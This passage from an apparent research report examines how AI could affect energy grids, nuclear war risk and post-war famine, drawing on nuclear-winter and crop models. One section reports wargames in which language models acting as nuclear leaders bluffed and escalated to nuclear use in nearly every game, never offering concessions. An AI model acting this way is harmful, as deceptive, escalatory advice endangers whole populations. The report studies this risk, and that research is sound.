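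The model assumes that grids expand fairly smoothly and leaves out regulation, so it could be too optimistic about construction. Like Nachtrieb and Smith's forecast, its forecast for 2060 can't be tested yet. But it includes the main factors that could slow AI's growth, and several of them are already visible. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027, and says bottlenecks have made the most aggressive forecasts for the next few years less likely. It thinks growth after 2030 could exceed its current projections.

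### Shortages on particular grids

Data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity, but they tend to cluster in a few places. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Britain's peak demand is currently 45 GW. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) gives a similar total for 93 large "AI factories" around the world. Data centres drawing 50 GW all year would use about 440 TWh, nearly as much as all the world's data centres used in 2025.

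Developers will not build all of these projects. In the United States, many developers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power from natural gas, but satellite images show that only about a fifth of these gas-powered projects have started clearing land or building. A data centre that generates its own power needs generating capacity 30–70% above its demand to keep running when a generator fails or the load suddenly rises. The load on an AI data centre can swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second. Moving off the grid therefore shifts the shortage to gas turbines, for which orders rose by 70% in 2025.

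*Limits to AI Growth* (2025) describes this process in general terms, using diagrams of feedback loops. When AI companies reach a limit, they find a way around it that lets growth continue for a while and shifts the burden to other people. The paper warns of "overshoot and collapse", as in World3, but its diagrams contain no numbers, so they cannot show whether a collapse would follow. Its examples are better evidence of local harm than of collapse. Google planned a data centre in Uruguay during a drought, and the centre was expected to use enough water for 55,000 people. In Taiwan, blackouts on an overstretched grid affected more than 5 million people, and the chipmaker TSMC may use as much electricity as New Zealand by 2030.

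Whether new data centres make electricity scarcer or more expensive depends on how much spare capacity a region has. The IEA points out that on a grid with spare capacity, a large and steady customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs. Prices are more likely to rise where supply is already tight, because a data centre can be ready years before the power stations and cables it needs.

On the time scale of AI scenarios, these regional shortages matter more than global depletion or AI's own contribution to warming. Competition for electricity, chips, turbines and minerals can become a political problem within a few years, and some of these goods come from only a handful of countries. Such competition may or may not make war more likely, but war does affect energy supplies and prices. The IEA reports that in 2026 the war in the Middle East disrupted shipments of liquefied gas through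 the Strait of Hormuz and pushed gas prices in Asia and Europe to their highest levels since 2022–23. Combatants have also attacked data centres.

A coupled model could represent this by giving each region a stock of spare generating capacity. New data centres would draw it down at once, new power stations would add to it only after several years, and a war could destroy capacity or cut off its fuel. The model could then show a serious shortage in one region in 2030 even while the world had plenty of coal, gas and sunlight.

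## From AI to nuclear war

Shortages of electricity and chips are only one way AI could make nuclear war more likely. AI could also shorten the time leaders have to judge a warning of attack, help one state find another's nuclear weapons, or give a state that is losing the race for advanced AI a reason to strike early. A model that ties war only to scarcity leaves these out.

AI could also kill people without nuclear weapons, for example through swarms of autonomous drones. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, doubt that such swarms will soon kill even a million people, their threshold for a global catastrophe, because existing weapons of mass destruction can do so more cheaply. They see much more danger in AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons and the systems that command them.

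### Baseline estimates and the "AI factor"

A modeller needs an annual chance of nuclear war without AI before adjusting it for AI. The simplest estimate comes from the historical record, in which nuclear powers have not used nuclear weapons against each other for about 80 years. If the chance of such a war had been 1% every year, the probability of 80 years without one would have been 45%. At 0.1% a year it would have been 92%, and at 3.7% only 5%. Rates much above 4% are therefore implausible, but the record is consistent with both 1% and 0.1%. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) also raises the possibility of survivorship bias, since people can study only the crises that ended without nuclear use.

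Another method splits the path to nuclear war into steps. If nuclear powers have a serious crisis once every ten years, one crisis in ten leads to fighting, and one such conflict in ten turns nuclear, the annual chance is 0.1%. Each step is easier to discuss than the total, but there is very little data on how often these conflicts turn nuclear. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 without using nuclear weapons, and there are few other cases. Doubling the likelihood of each step would multiply the result by eight. Modellers can also ask experts, but the estimates that Willis and colleagues collected are too far apart to establish the rate.

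The modeller can then multiply the baseline by an "AI factor". The table shows the chance of war over 20 years for two baselines and three invented factors.

| Annual chance without AI | AI halves it | AI has no effect | AI triples it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 46% |

The factor is a judgement, because there are no nuclear wars to count, with or without AI. Researchers won't be able to measure it soon either, because even if AI tripled the annual chance of nuclear war from 0.5% to 1.5%, the probability of a decade without one would fall only from 95% to 86%.

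A single factor also hides how AI is supposed to cause the war. Suppose a baseline risk of 0.5% consists of 0.1% for false warnings, 0.3% for crises that escalate and 0.1% for planned attacks. If AI triples only the risk from false warnings, the total rises to 0.7%, so the overall factor is 1.4, not 3. The split is still guesswork, but readers can dispute each part, and the modeller can test a policy such as better radar on the part it would change.

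### Faster decisions and false warnings

An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, so leaders who want to launch before losing their own missiles have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. In 1979, an American warning computer running a training tape showed a massive Soviet attack, and staff checked the warning against other sensors. In 1983, a Soviet satellite registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false.

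A model of this route needs three numbers:

yearly hazard = false alarms per year × share that checks fail to catch × chance that leaders then launch

If serious false alarms occur once every ten years, checks miss 1% of them, and a missed alarm has a 50% chance of leading to a launch, the chance of a launch caused by a false alarm is 0.05% a year. If faster weapons leave so little time that the checks miss 10% of false alarms, that chance rises to 0.5% a year.

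AI could raise or lower each number. It could compare data from many sensors in seconds and dismiss a false alarm that would confuse a tired officer. But Maas and colleagues warn that AI systems fail in unexpected ways, that adversaries can deceive them, and that adding them to military systems creates new opportunities for technical faults and human error. Governments may also be tempted to remove people from the process. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less control.

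The public evidence is mostly about conventional war. According to the South China Morning Post, the American military used AI more in the 2026 war with Iran than in any earlier conflict, including a system called Maven that analysed data and recommended operations. This is good evidence that armed forces will let AI prepare urgent decisions, but it doesn't show how often a nuclear warning system raises a false alarm or how a president would respond to one.

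The most direct remedies give people more time and better information. Satellites and radars that work on different principles are unlikely to produce the same error, and a hotline lets leaders ask each other what is happening. Missiles that take hours to prepare can't be launched in the first ten minutes after a warning.

### Threats to retaliatory forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. States protect this ability by hiding missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. If AI could find these submarines and launchers in sonar recordings and satellite images, or help hackers disable the other side's command system, an attacker might hope to escape retaliation.

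A simulation should model each government's estimate of how many warheads would survive a first strike. One of Payne's fictional states has 347 warheads. An attacker able to destroy half of them would face retaliation from about 170. If it could destroy 90%, about 35 would survive, still enough to devastate a large country, but at 99% only three or four would be left. The last improvements in tracking therefore matter far more than the early ones, and with so few warheads left, a missile defence that could stop a handful would matter too.

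The weaker state might respond to tracking by keeping its missiles on higher alert or letting more officers launch them. Both changes make a false alarm more dangerous, so a model that estimates the effects of tracking and false warnings separately will understate their combined risk.

The evidence for this route is mainly theoretical. No government has publicly shown that it can find all of a major rival's submarines, and Maas and colleagues expect technical and organisational obstacles to slow the military use of AI. A state can also protect its forces with more decoys, quieter submarines and more secure communications. Building more warheads would also help. In a coupled model, this would make war less likely but more damaging, because a war would produce more fires and soot, which the next section connects to famine.

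### Attacking to stop a rival's AI

A government might attack a rival because it expects the rival's AI to give it permanent military superiority. Let *q* be the probability the government assigns to that outcome, *D* the harm it would suffer as a result, and *W* the harm it would suffer in a war that would certainly prevent that outcome. Attacking looks worthwhile if *q* × *D* is greater than *W*. If *W* is half of *D*, *q* has to exceed 50%. One intelligence report about a breakthrough could raise *q* from 30% to 60% in a week, even if neither side had built any new weapons.

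A model of this route would therefore have to include the gap between the competitors, how decisive each thinks the gap is, and how well each can see the other's progress. It would also have to include the chance that an attack fails, which the simple inequality omits. Deterrence might hold even when *q* is high, because a nuclear-armed rival can make *W* very large.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and rate the risk of war in each.

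| Scenario | What governments do | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Build the means to stop dangerous AI development together, and eventually use them | Low |
| Light-Touch | Leave development to companies, with few controls | Medium |
| US National Project | The United States races for control of AI worldwide | High |
| Threat of Sabotage | States slow one another down by threatening to disrupt AI projects | High |

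These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgement, and both work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt. A modeller can't convert "high" into an annual probability. Their account of when mutual threats might keep the peace is more useful. Each state has to be able to see and disrupt its rivals' projects. Both are probably possible while training a leading AI system takes many thousands of advanced chips, but Barnett and Scher worry that this could change. A state that could no longer monitor a rival might assume the worst.

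Monitoring chips and data centres could reduce the danger by showing that a rival is not racing ahead. But an inspection that reveals a large lead could also encourage an attack, so verification works best alongside a limit both sides have accepted.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game in which players act as leaders of the United States, China and large technology companies in a race for what its designers call "radically transformative AI". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent expert interviewed the game's three senior facilitators about what they had seen.

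According to the facilitators, the race often split players into national blocs, and the losing bloc then used military action to stop the winner deploying its AI. Players sometimes used force earlier, usually over Taiwan, a centre of chip production. Damage to the chip supply slowed AI development and increased instability, but didn't stop the race. Several teams often reached the final technology at about the same time, so the fear that one winner would take everything was sometimes mistaken.

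Players could agree to slow down, but the agreements were hard to trust, and deception was common even after signing. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between competitors. The facilitators came to think that any agreement to slow down must guarantee the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments. That guarantee lowers *D*, the harm a state expects from losing the race.

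A game of this kind can reveal moves that a modeller hadn't considered and show how reasonable people can move from rivalry to war without wanting war, but it can't be used to estimate a hazard rate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that military action happened "often", without giving a count, and they rely on the memories of people who ran the game. The game also starts with a race and is meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it reveals little about how likely a race is. Players don't risk their own lives or families, and a session has to reach an ending within hours.

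### Do shortages cause wars between states?

There is much stronger evidence that scarcity leads to violence within countries than to war between them, although many scenarios assume it leads to war. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel combined 60 earlier studies in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (2013) and found that a shift of one standard deviation towards hotter weather or more extreme rainfall typically increased conflict between groups by 14%. Much of this conflict was rioting, ethnic violence and civil war.

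Buhaug and 25 co-authors disputed the result in 2014, arguing that the studies overlapped, that the sample was unrepresentative, and that civil conflict did not respond consistently to climate. A later project brought together researchers from both camps. In *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (2019), Mach and colleagues report that eleven experts thought climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century, and considered poverty and weak government more important.

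Caselli, Morelli and Rohner found in *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015) that neighbouring states are more likely to fight when one of them has oil near the border. But Meierding argues in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020) that states rarely start a major war to seize oil, because fighting damages the wells, occupation is expensive, and foreign companies are reluctant to invest afterwards.

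Water has led to even less war, and governments that need the same river for decades have good reasons to negotiate. Aaron Wolf's research group at Oregon State University catalogued about 1,800 dealings between states over shared rivers in the second half of the twentieth century. About two thirds were cooperative, and none was a formal war over water.

An invader would also gain little by seizing the goods that AI needs. Shelling can ruin a chip factory, and even an intact one needs foreign machines and chemicals to operate. A country short of electricity can usually build power stations for less than a war would cost. Attacking to deny chips to a rival makes more sense, but that is preventive war, not a fight for resources.

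To include scarcity, a model would need data on which states lack a resource, whether a neighbour has it, and whether they could buy it instead. Shortages should raise the risk of civil conflict more than the risk of war between states, and the range for the effect on war between states should include zero. Shared reserves, open trade and river treaties could further weaken the link between shortages and war. The model should also record which countries have nuclear weapons, because a conflict over drought between two states without them can't directly start a nuclear war.

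### Language models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

Payne, a researcher at King's College London, tested how AI systems behave in a crisis. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Groups led by Rivera and by Lamparth had published simpler wargames with language models in 2024, but the models they tested are now obsolete.

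In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and then secretly chose what to do. The announcement could be a bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough territorial lead ended the game. Nuclear actions carried a 5–15% chance of an accident that escalated the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

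In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in limited strikes on the battlefield. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it did this or escalated further.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

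All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the accident rule caused the other two cases, both involving GPT-5.2. In one of these, on turn 19 of 20, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes that it described as limited to military targets, and the accident turned them into a full strategic attack. A simulation could use this mechanism to show how a small mistake that would be harmless in a diplomatic dispute becomes disastrous once leaders have escalated close to all-out war.

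GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, so threats seldom made them back down. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

The rules explain part of this aggression. A player gained ground by escalating further than its opponent, so restraint was often a losing strategy. GPT-5.2 was cautious in its four open-ended games against other models and lost them all, but it won six of the eight games with deadlines. Some of the instructions also included a statement that the model's opportunity might not come again. A nuclear strike in the game reduced military strength and shifted territory, but did not kill anyone the player had reason to care about. Payne suggests that real leaders may avoid nuclear weapons partly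 out of fear, which the models lack.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, that newer models may behave differently, and that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. The games also had no human players for comparison. The results are still a strong reason to test military AI under time pressure, because a model looked restrained in one setting but not in another.

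These games are a bad source for a hazard rate. Every game began in a serious crisis with an AI in command, so the results can't be used to estimate how often such crises occur or what share of decisions governments leave to AI. A simulation of the real world needs both figures. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The more plausible risk is that a model recommends options to a president who has ten minutes to read them.

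### Agreements on human control

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, as Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) reports. That short statement took a year of difficult diplomacy, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to begin talks between their governments on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

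Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, at least by the American account. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December.

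Wider agreements have made slower progress. The United States and China both declined to join a declaration at an international summit on military AI in Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. At the United Nations, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to a notice by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. But at the September talks in Geneva, American and Russian diplomats reportedly deleted a requirement that AI weapons operate in a "predictable and reliable" way, according to anonymous accounts in Yu's (2026) *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*. The Science Diplomat reported in November that governments had agreed to start drafting rules and finish within two years, but had not decided whether the rules will be binding.

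A promise to keep nuclear launches under human control mainly reduces the chance that a machine starts a war alone. AI can still raise the alarm, identify targets and rank options, and an official's approval after two minutes still counts as human control. The promise also doesn't make submarines harder to find or a country that is losing the AI race less afraid. Compliance is harder to check than the number of missiles, because inspectors can't easily tell whether an officer would be free to reject a computer's advice. A modeller could therefore lower the hazard of an automatic launch after such an agreement, but should leave the other hazards unchanged unless governments also add decision time, protect their retaliatory forces or accept limits on the AI race.

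## From nuclear war and climate shocks to famine

In the best-known estimate for a war between the United States and Russia, the bombs kill about 360 million people and hunger kills about fifteen times as many. Many of the hungry live in countries that were not attacked. The cause is nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the clouds. No rain falls there to wash the soot out, as *Public health and nuclear winter* explains, so it spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years.

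Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published that estimate in 2022. They used a series of models, each taking its inputs from the one before.

| Step | Model or method | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and targets | Assumed wars | Number, size and location of explosions |
| Fires | Arithmetic with estimates of the fuel in cities | Tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere |
| Climate | Community Earth System Model | Sunlight, temperature and rainfall |
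| Crops and fish | A crop model (CLM5crop) and a fishery model (BOATS) | Changes in harvests, pasture and fish catch |
| Food supply | Accounting with United Nations data on production, trade and diets | Calories per person in each country |
| Deaths | Division of each country's calories by a survival ration | Number of people without food |

### From bombs to soot

Hess (2020), in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, describes how researchers estimate the soot. In simplified form, they multiply four quantities:

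soot = area burned × fuel burned per square metre × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that escapes rain

A war between India and Pakistan would leave 5 million tonnes of soot in the air, the amount in the smallest case that Xia and colleagues studied, if 100 bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, each burned 13 square kilometres containing 240 kg of fuel per square metre, 2% of the fuel became soot and rain removed a fifth of the soot. These fuel and soot figures are only illustrative. If rain removed four fifths of the soot instead, 1.2 million tonnes would remain. The result is proportional to the area burned, the fuel per square metre, the share of fuel that becomes soot and the share of soot that remains after rain.

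### From soot to harvests

The climate model starts with the soot already in the upper atmosphere. The soot absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further, while the ground below cools. Average temperatures over cropland fall by up to 1.5 °C after an injection of 5 million tonnes of soot and by up to 14.8 °C after 150 million. *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) reports that the larger injection cooled the planet as a whole by more than 8 °C in two climate models. During the last Ice Age, the planet was about 5 °C colder than today.

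The crop model then simulates how maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat grow in the altered weather. Plants ripen later in the cold, and some never ripen. With 5 million tonnes of soot, the calories from these crops fall by an average of 7% over the first five years, which is more than in any year since records began in 1961. With 47 million tonnes, they fall by up to 50%, and with 150 million by about 90% in the third and fourth years. The oceans cool less than the land, but wild sea fish can't make up for the lost crops because they provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

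Cooling doesn't rise in proportion to soot. In *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues (2025) tested smaller injections of 12 to 24 million tonnes in a Canadian climate model. Doubling the soot put 2.6 times as much into the high layer where it lasts for years, because denser soot heats the air more and rises further. Average cooling in years 6 to 15 increased 3.6 times, from 0.17 °C to 0.62 °C. A simulation that halved the cooling from the 24-million-tonne case to represent the smaller war would therefore exaggerate that war's later effects.

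In the smaller simulated war, injecting soot in January made the Earth's surface about 0.4 °C warmer than normal in the first northern summer, because the hot, sooty air radiated heat downwards. No earlier study had reported this warming. Cheung and colleagues want other groups to look for it because their model represents the stratosphere coarsely and became unstable above about 40 million tonnes of soot.

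### The death totals

The table shows Xia and colleagues' results for the second year after each war, assuming that all international food trade has stopped. The first five wars are between India and Pakistan. In the last, the bombs fall on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and the United Kingdom.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | Change in food calories if farmers keep all livestock | Change if half of feed grain goes to people | People without food |
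|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | −8% | +14% | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | −24% | −6% | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | −33% | −17% | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | −42% | −28% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | −49% | −37% | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | −81% | −77% | 5.3 billion |

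The last column assumes that half of the feed grain goes to people and the rest still feeds animals. Xia and colleagues assumed that each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to survive and work while underweight, and gives everyone else nothing. They counted the people without food as dead by the end of the second year. A country of 10 million people with 1,000 kilocalories per person a day could keep about 5.2 million alive. If it shared the food equally, everyone would slowly starve. The death totals are therefore the lowest possible without trade, and no real government could or would divide food this way.

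The famine figures also start from the full 2010 population of 6.7 billion, without subtracting the people the bombs killed directly, so adding direct deaths to famine deaths would count some people twice.

### The effect of stopping trade

In the first row of the table, the world has 14% more food calories than before the war, yet 255 million people have nothing to eat. The extra food comes from feeding grain to people instead of animals, but it stays in the countries that grew it. American food calories rise by 71%, while countries that depend on imports do not have enough.

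Xia and colleagues remove trade with a simple ratio:

calories without trade = calories with trade × (home production ÷ home supply)

A country that grows 60 of every 100 tonnes of wheat it uses keeps 60% of its wheat calories if trade stops. By the same accounting, ending trade in 2010 with normal harvests and no war would have left about 5% of the population, or 350 million people, without food. That is more than the 255 million deaths in the smallest war, where the redirected feed more than makes up for the lost harvests. Those deaths therefore result much more from the loss of trade than from soot.

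Trade remains decisive even in much larger wars. After an injection of 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if countries shared it equally, people ate all the feed grain and households wasted nothing. With the same harvests, the table gives 2.5 billion deaths. At 150 million tonnes, the world wouldn't grow enough for everyone, however it shared the food.

Neither extreme is a forecast, because although governments do restrict exports when prices rise, a complete and permanent halt would be unprecedented, and so would equal shares for everyone. A coupled model should vary the amount of trade between runs, and could also make trade depend on the war, since ships, ports and payment systems may not survive. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a "limited" exchange could sharply raise food prices and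 break water and power systems when people most need their governments.

Several omissions make the totals too low. The crop model leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, fallout and damage from ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) analyses simulations of the ultraviolet damage. In the 150-million-tonne case, the world loses up to about three quarters of its ozone layer, so dangerous ultraviolet light would reach the ground as the soot cleared. Other omissions make the totals too high. The main one is that farmers never switch to hardier crops or varieties and never move their fields to warmer regions. For every case above 5 million tonnes, the results come from a single run of one climate model and from one crop model.

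### The dispute over soot

All these results depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, which is the most disputed number in the chain. Robock, Brian Toon of the University of Colorado and their colleagues have argued since the 1980s that burning cities could send up enough soot to cause a famine. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, reached the opposite conclusion for a regional war.

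Hess compares the Los Alamos study with a 2014 study by Michael Mills, Toon, Robock and a colleague. Both groups simulated the same war, with 100 bombs of 15 kilotons each, using the same climate model.

| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the soot figure | Estimates of the fuel in Indian and Pakistani cities | Computer simulation of a fire in an American suburb |
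| Soot produced | 5 million tonnes | About 3.7 million tonnes |
| Starting height | 9 to 13.5 km | Mostly below 9 km |
| Fate of the soot | 60–70% reaches the stratosphere within weeks | Rain removes most of it within two months |
| Cooling | Severe, for more than a decade | Much smaller, and gone within five years |

The Los Alamos team also ran the climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed high in the atmosphere and found cooling similar to that in earlier studies. The two groups therefore agree about what soot in the stratosphere would do but disagree about the fires.

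Robock and colleagues objected in 2019 that Reisner's team had not simulated a firestorm, in which many fires merge into one and drive a single tall column of smoke, as happened in Hamburg and Hiroshima. A rule of thumb from the Second World War is that a firestorm needs at least 40 kg of fuel per square metre. The simulated suburb near Atlanta had 1.4 kg per square metre in the area that a bomb would burn. The simulation also lasted only 40 minutes, while real firestorms burned for hours. It used dry air, whereas in moist air water vapour condenses in the rising smoke and releases heat, which lifts the smoke further.

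Reisner's team responded in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019). They ran new simulations with more fuel, including one with 40 kg per square metre and one with about 720. They argued that a short simulation was enough, because most of the soot that can reach the upper atmosphere leaves the fire early. They accepted that they had not simulated a firestorm, but thought one unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. Concrete buildings bury their contents when they collapse, and buried fuel smoulders for lack of oxygen. They also pointed out that their simulations turned all the burned fuel into soot, which real fires don't do. They agreed that the question of moisture needed more research.

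In 2022, Tarshish and Romps found that smoke from a firestorm needs the heat released by condensing water to reach the stratosphere, so the dry air in the Los Alamos simulations probably kept the smoke too low. But the condensing water also forms clouds, which can rain the soot out.

*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), from Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, suggests that both sides could be right about different cities. In its simulations, fires that burned 10 kg of fuel per square metre had no effect on the global climate. When 100 simultaneous fires each burned 160 kg per square metre, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. The effect lasted about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier work.

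Few historical events can serve as tests. Hiroshima had a firestorm and Nagasaki did not, probably because of its hills. Smoke from large forest fires in Canada and Australia rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for months, which supports the idea that sunlight lifts soot. But those fires put at most 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest case that Xia and colleagues studied.

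Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that since the 1980s, scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly expected severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories have mostly doubted it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in the answer, because a first strike makes less sense if its smoke would starve the attacker. That interest is a fair reason to want independent checks, but it isn't evidence about how concrete burns, and the Livermore result doesn't fit the pattern neatly.

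A modeller could therefore draw the amount of soot from a wide range, from near zero to the estimates by Toon's group. Each run should use one draw for all cities, because if the Los Alamos team is right about concrete, its finding applies to hundreds of them. With a separate draw for each city, high and low values would largely cancel out, and the simulation would understate the uncertainty in total soot.

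### The National Academies' review

Congress asked the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine to review the evidence, and they published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The report follows the same chain from explosions to society, but its committee ran no models of its own, gave no death toll, and did not choose between the two groups. The committee found the greatest uncertainty at the two ends of the chain, in how cities burn and how people respond.

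The committee thought that many earlier studies had assumed wars that were too large. Some used tens of thousands of warheads, far more than exist today, and some assumed that countries would fire their whole arsenals, when about half is more likely. The committee proposed four wars for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 explosions. The largest has fewer than half the 4,400 explosions assumed in the estimate of 5.3 billion deaths. Deaths would not necessarily fall in proportion, because both the amount of soot and its effects depend on where the bombs fall.

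It mainly recommended that several research groups simulate the same wars with different models, as climate scientists already do for warming. Progress has been slow. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), an announcement of a lecture by Toon in October, says that no federal agency has set up a research programme. Nobody has properly measured the smoke from burning buildings, and satellite data on the size and type of buildings could greatly improve the fuel estimates. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) notes that a United Nations scientific panel is also at work, and Ross expects the panel's report in 2027.

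### Rationing, feed and resilient foods

Countries could reduce the deaths in several ways, which work at different speeds and in different sizes of war.

Rationing takes effect immediately. Suppose a country has four months of food in store and its next harvest is half the normal size, enough for another six months. The food lasts ten months if each person eats 2,300 kilocalories a day, and about twelve if each person eats 1,911. Xia and colleagues assume instead that people eat all stored food in the first year. Rationing provides this extra time only once, however, and the cold lasts for years.

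Redirecting animal feed to people helps most in smaller wars. In a war that produces 16 million tonnes of soot, giving people half of the feed grain reduces the worldwide loss of calories from 24% to 6%. With 150 million tonnes, it reduces the loss only from 81% to 77%, because hardly any feed grain grows. Eating the food that households now throw away would save about 260 million people in the larger war, but 5.1 billion would still be without food.

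Farmers could also plant hardier crops or move production to warmer regions. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* calculates which crops would feed New Zealand on the least land if all trade stopped. Wheat and carrots came first. But the frost-resistant crops New Zealand grows today would fall 26% short of its needs even without a nuclear winter, and 71% short in a severe one. These figures exclude its large dairy industry. Farmers would have to expand these crops quickly, with seed and machinery they may not have.

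The largest gains might come from resilient foods, which need little sunlight or tolerate the cold. Examples are seaweed, sugar made from wood in converted paper mills, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas or hydrogen. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies and promotes such foods. In *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Source After a Nuclear War* (2024), Jehn and other ALLFED researchers simulated seaweed farms in tropical seas and found that production could reach the equivalent of 45% of the world's food needs within 9 to 14 months. In the simulations, seaweed grew better after larger wars, because colder surface water sinks and brings up nutrients.

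Seaweed contains too much iodine for people to eat the whole harvest, so much of it would go to animal feed and fuel. Another study, *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, designed diets of resilient foods for the 150-million-tonne case. The diets met most nutritional needs, though some ran short of vitamins D, E and K. These calculations show that starvation on the scale in the table is not physically inevitable, but they don't show that the world would avoid it. New farms and factories need rope, steel, electricity and trade, which the war may have destroyed.

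A simulation should therefore treat resilient food as a stock of production capacity that takes months to build, and longer when war damage slows the work. If food stores run out in month 10 and new production starts in month 12, many people die in between, even if there is plenty of food in year three.

### Warming and hunger

Climate change reduces harvests much more slowly. In *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (2025), Hultgren and colleagues estimate that each degree of warming reduces global food production by about 120 kilocalories per person per day, after accounting for farmers' adaptation. At 0.25 °C per decade, warming between 2026 and 2050 would reduce it by about 70 kilocalories, or 2.5% of the 2,855 now available to the average person. Better seed and farming methods could more than offset that loss, so total production may keep rising.

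Some years are much worse than the average. A drought in one exporting country usually has little effect on world supply, because others can sell more. *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks* (Tigchelaar, Battisti and colleagues, 2018) estimates how often the four largest maize exporters would all lose more than a tenth of their harvest in the same year. The chance is close to zero today, but it rises to 7% a year with 2 °C of warming and to 86% with 4 °C, if farmers keep growing the same varieties in the same places. A model that applies a smooth yearly loss can't produce such years, when governments ban exports and prices jump.

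More abrupt changes are also possible. Live Science's *'There are no easy answers here'* reports on a study that forecasts a steep fall in food production if major Atlantic currents collapse.

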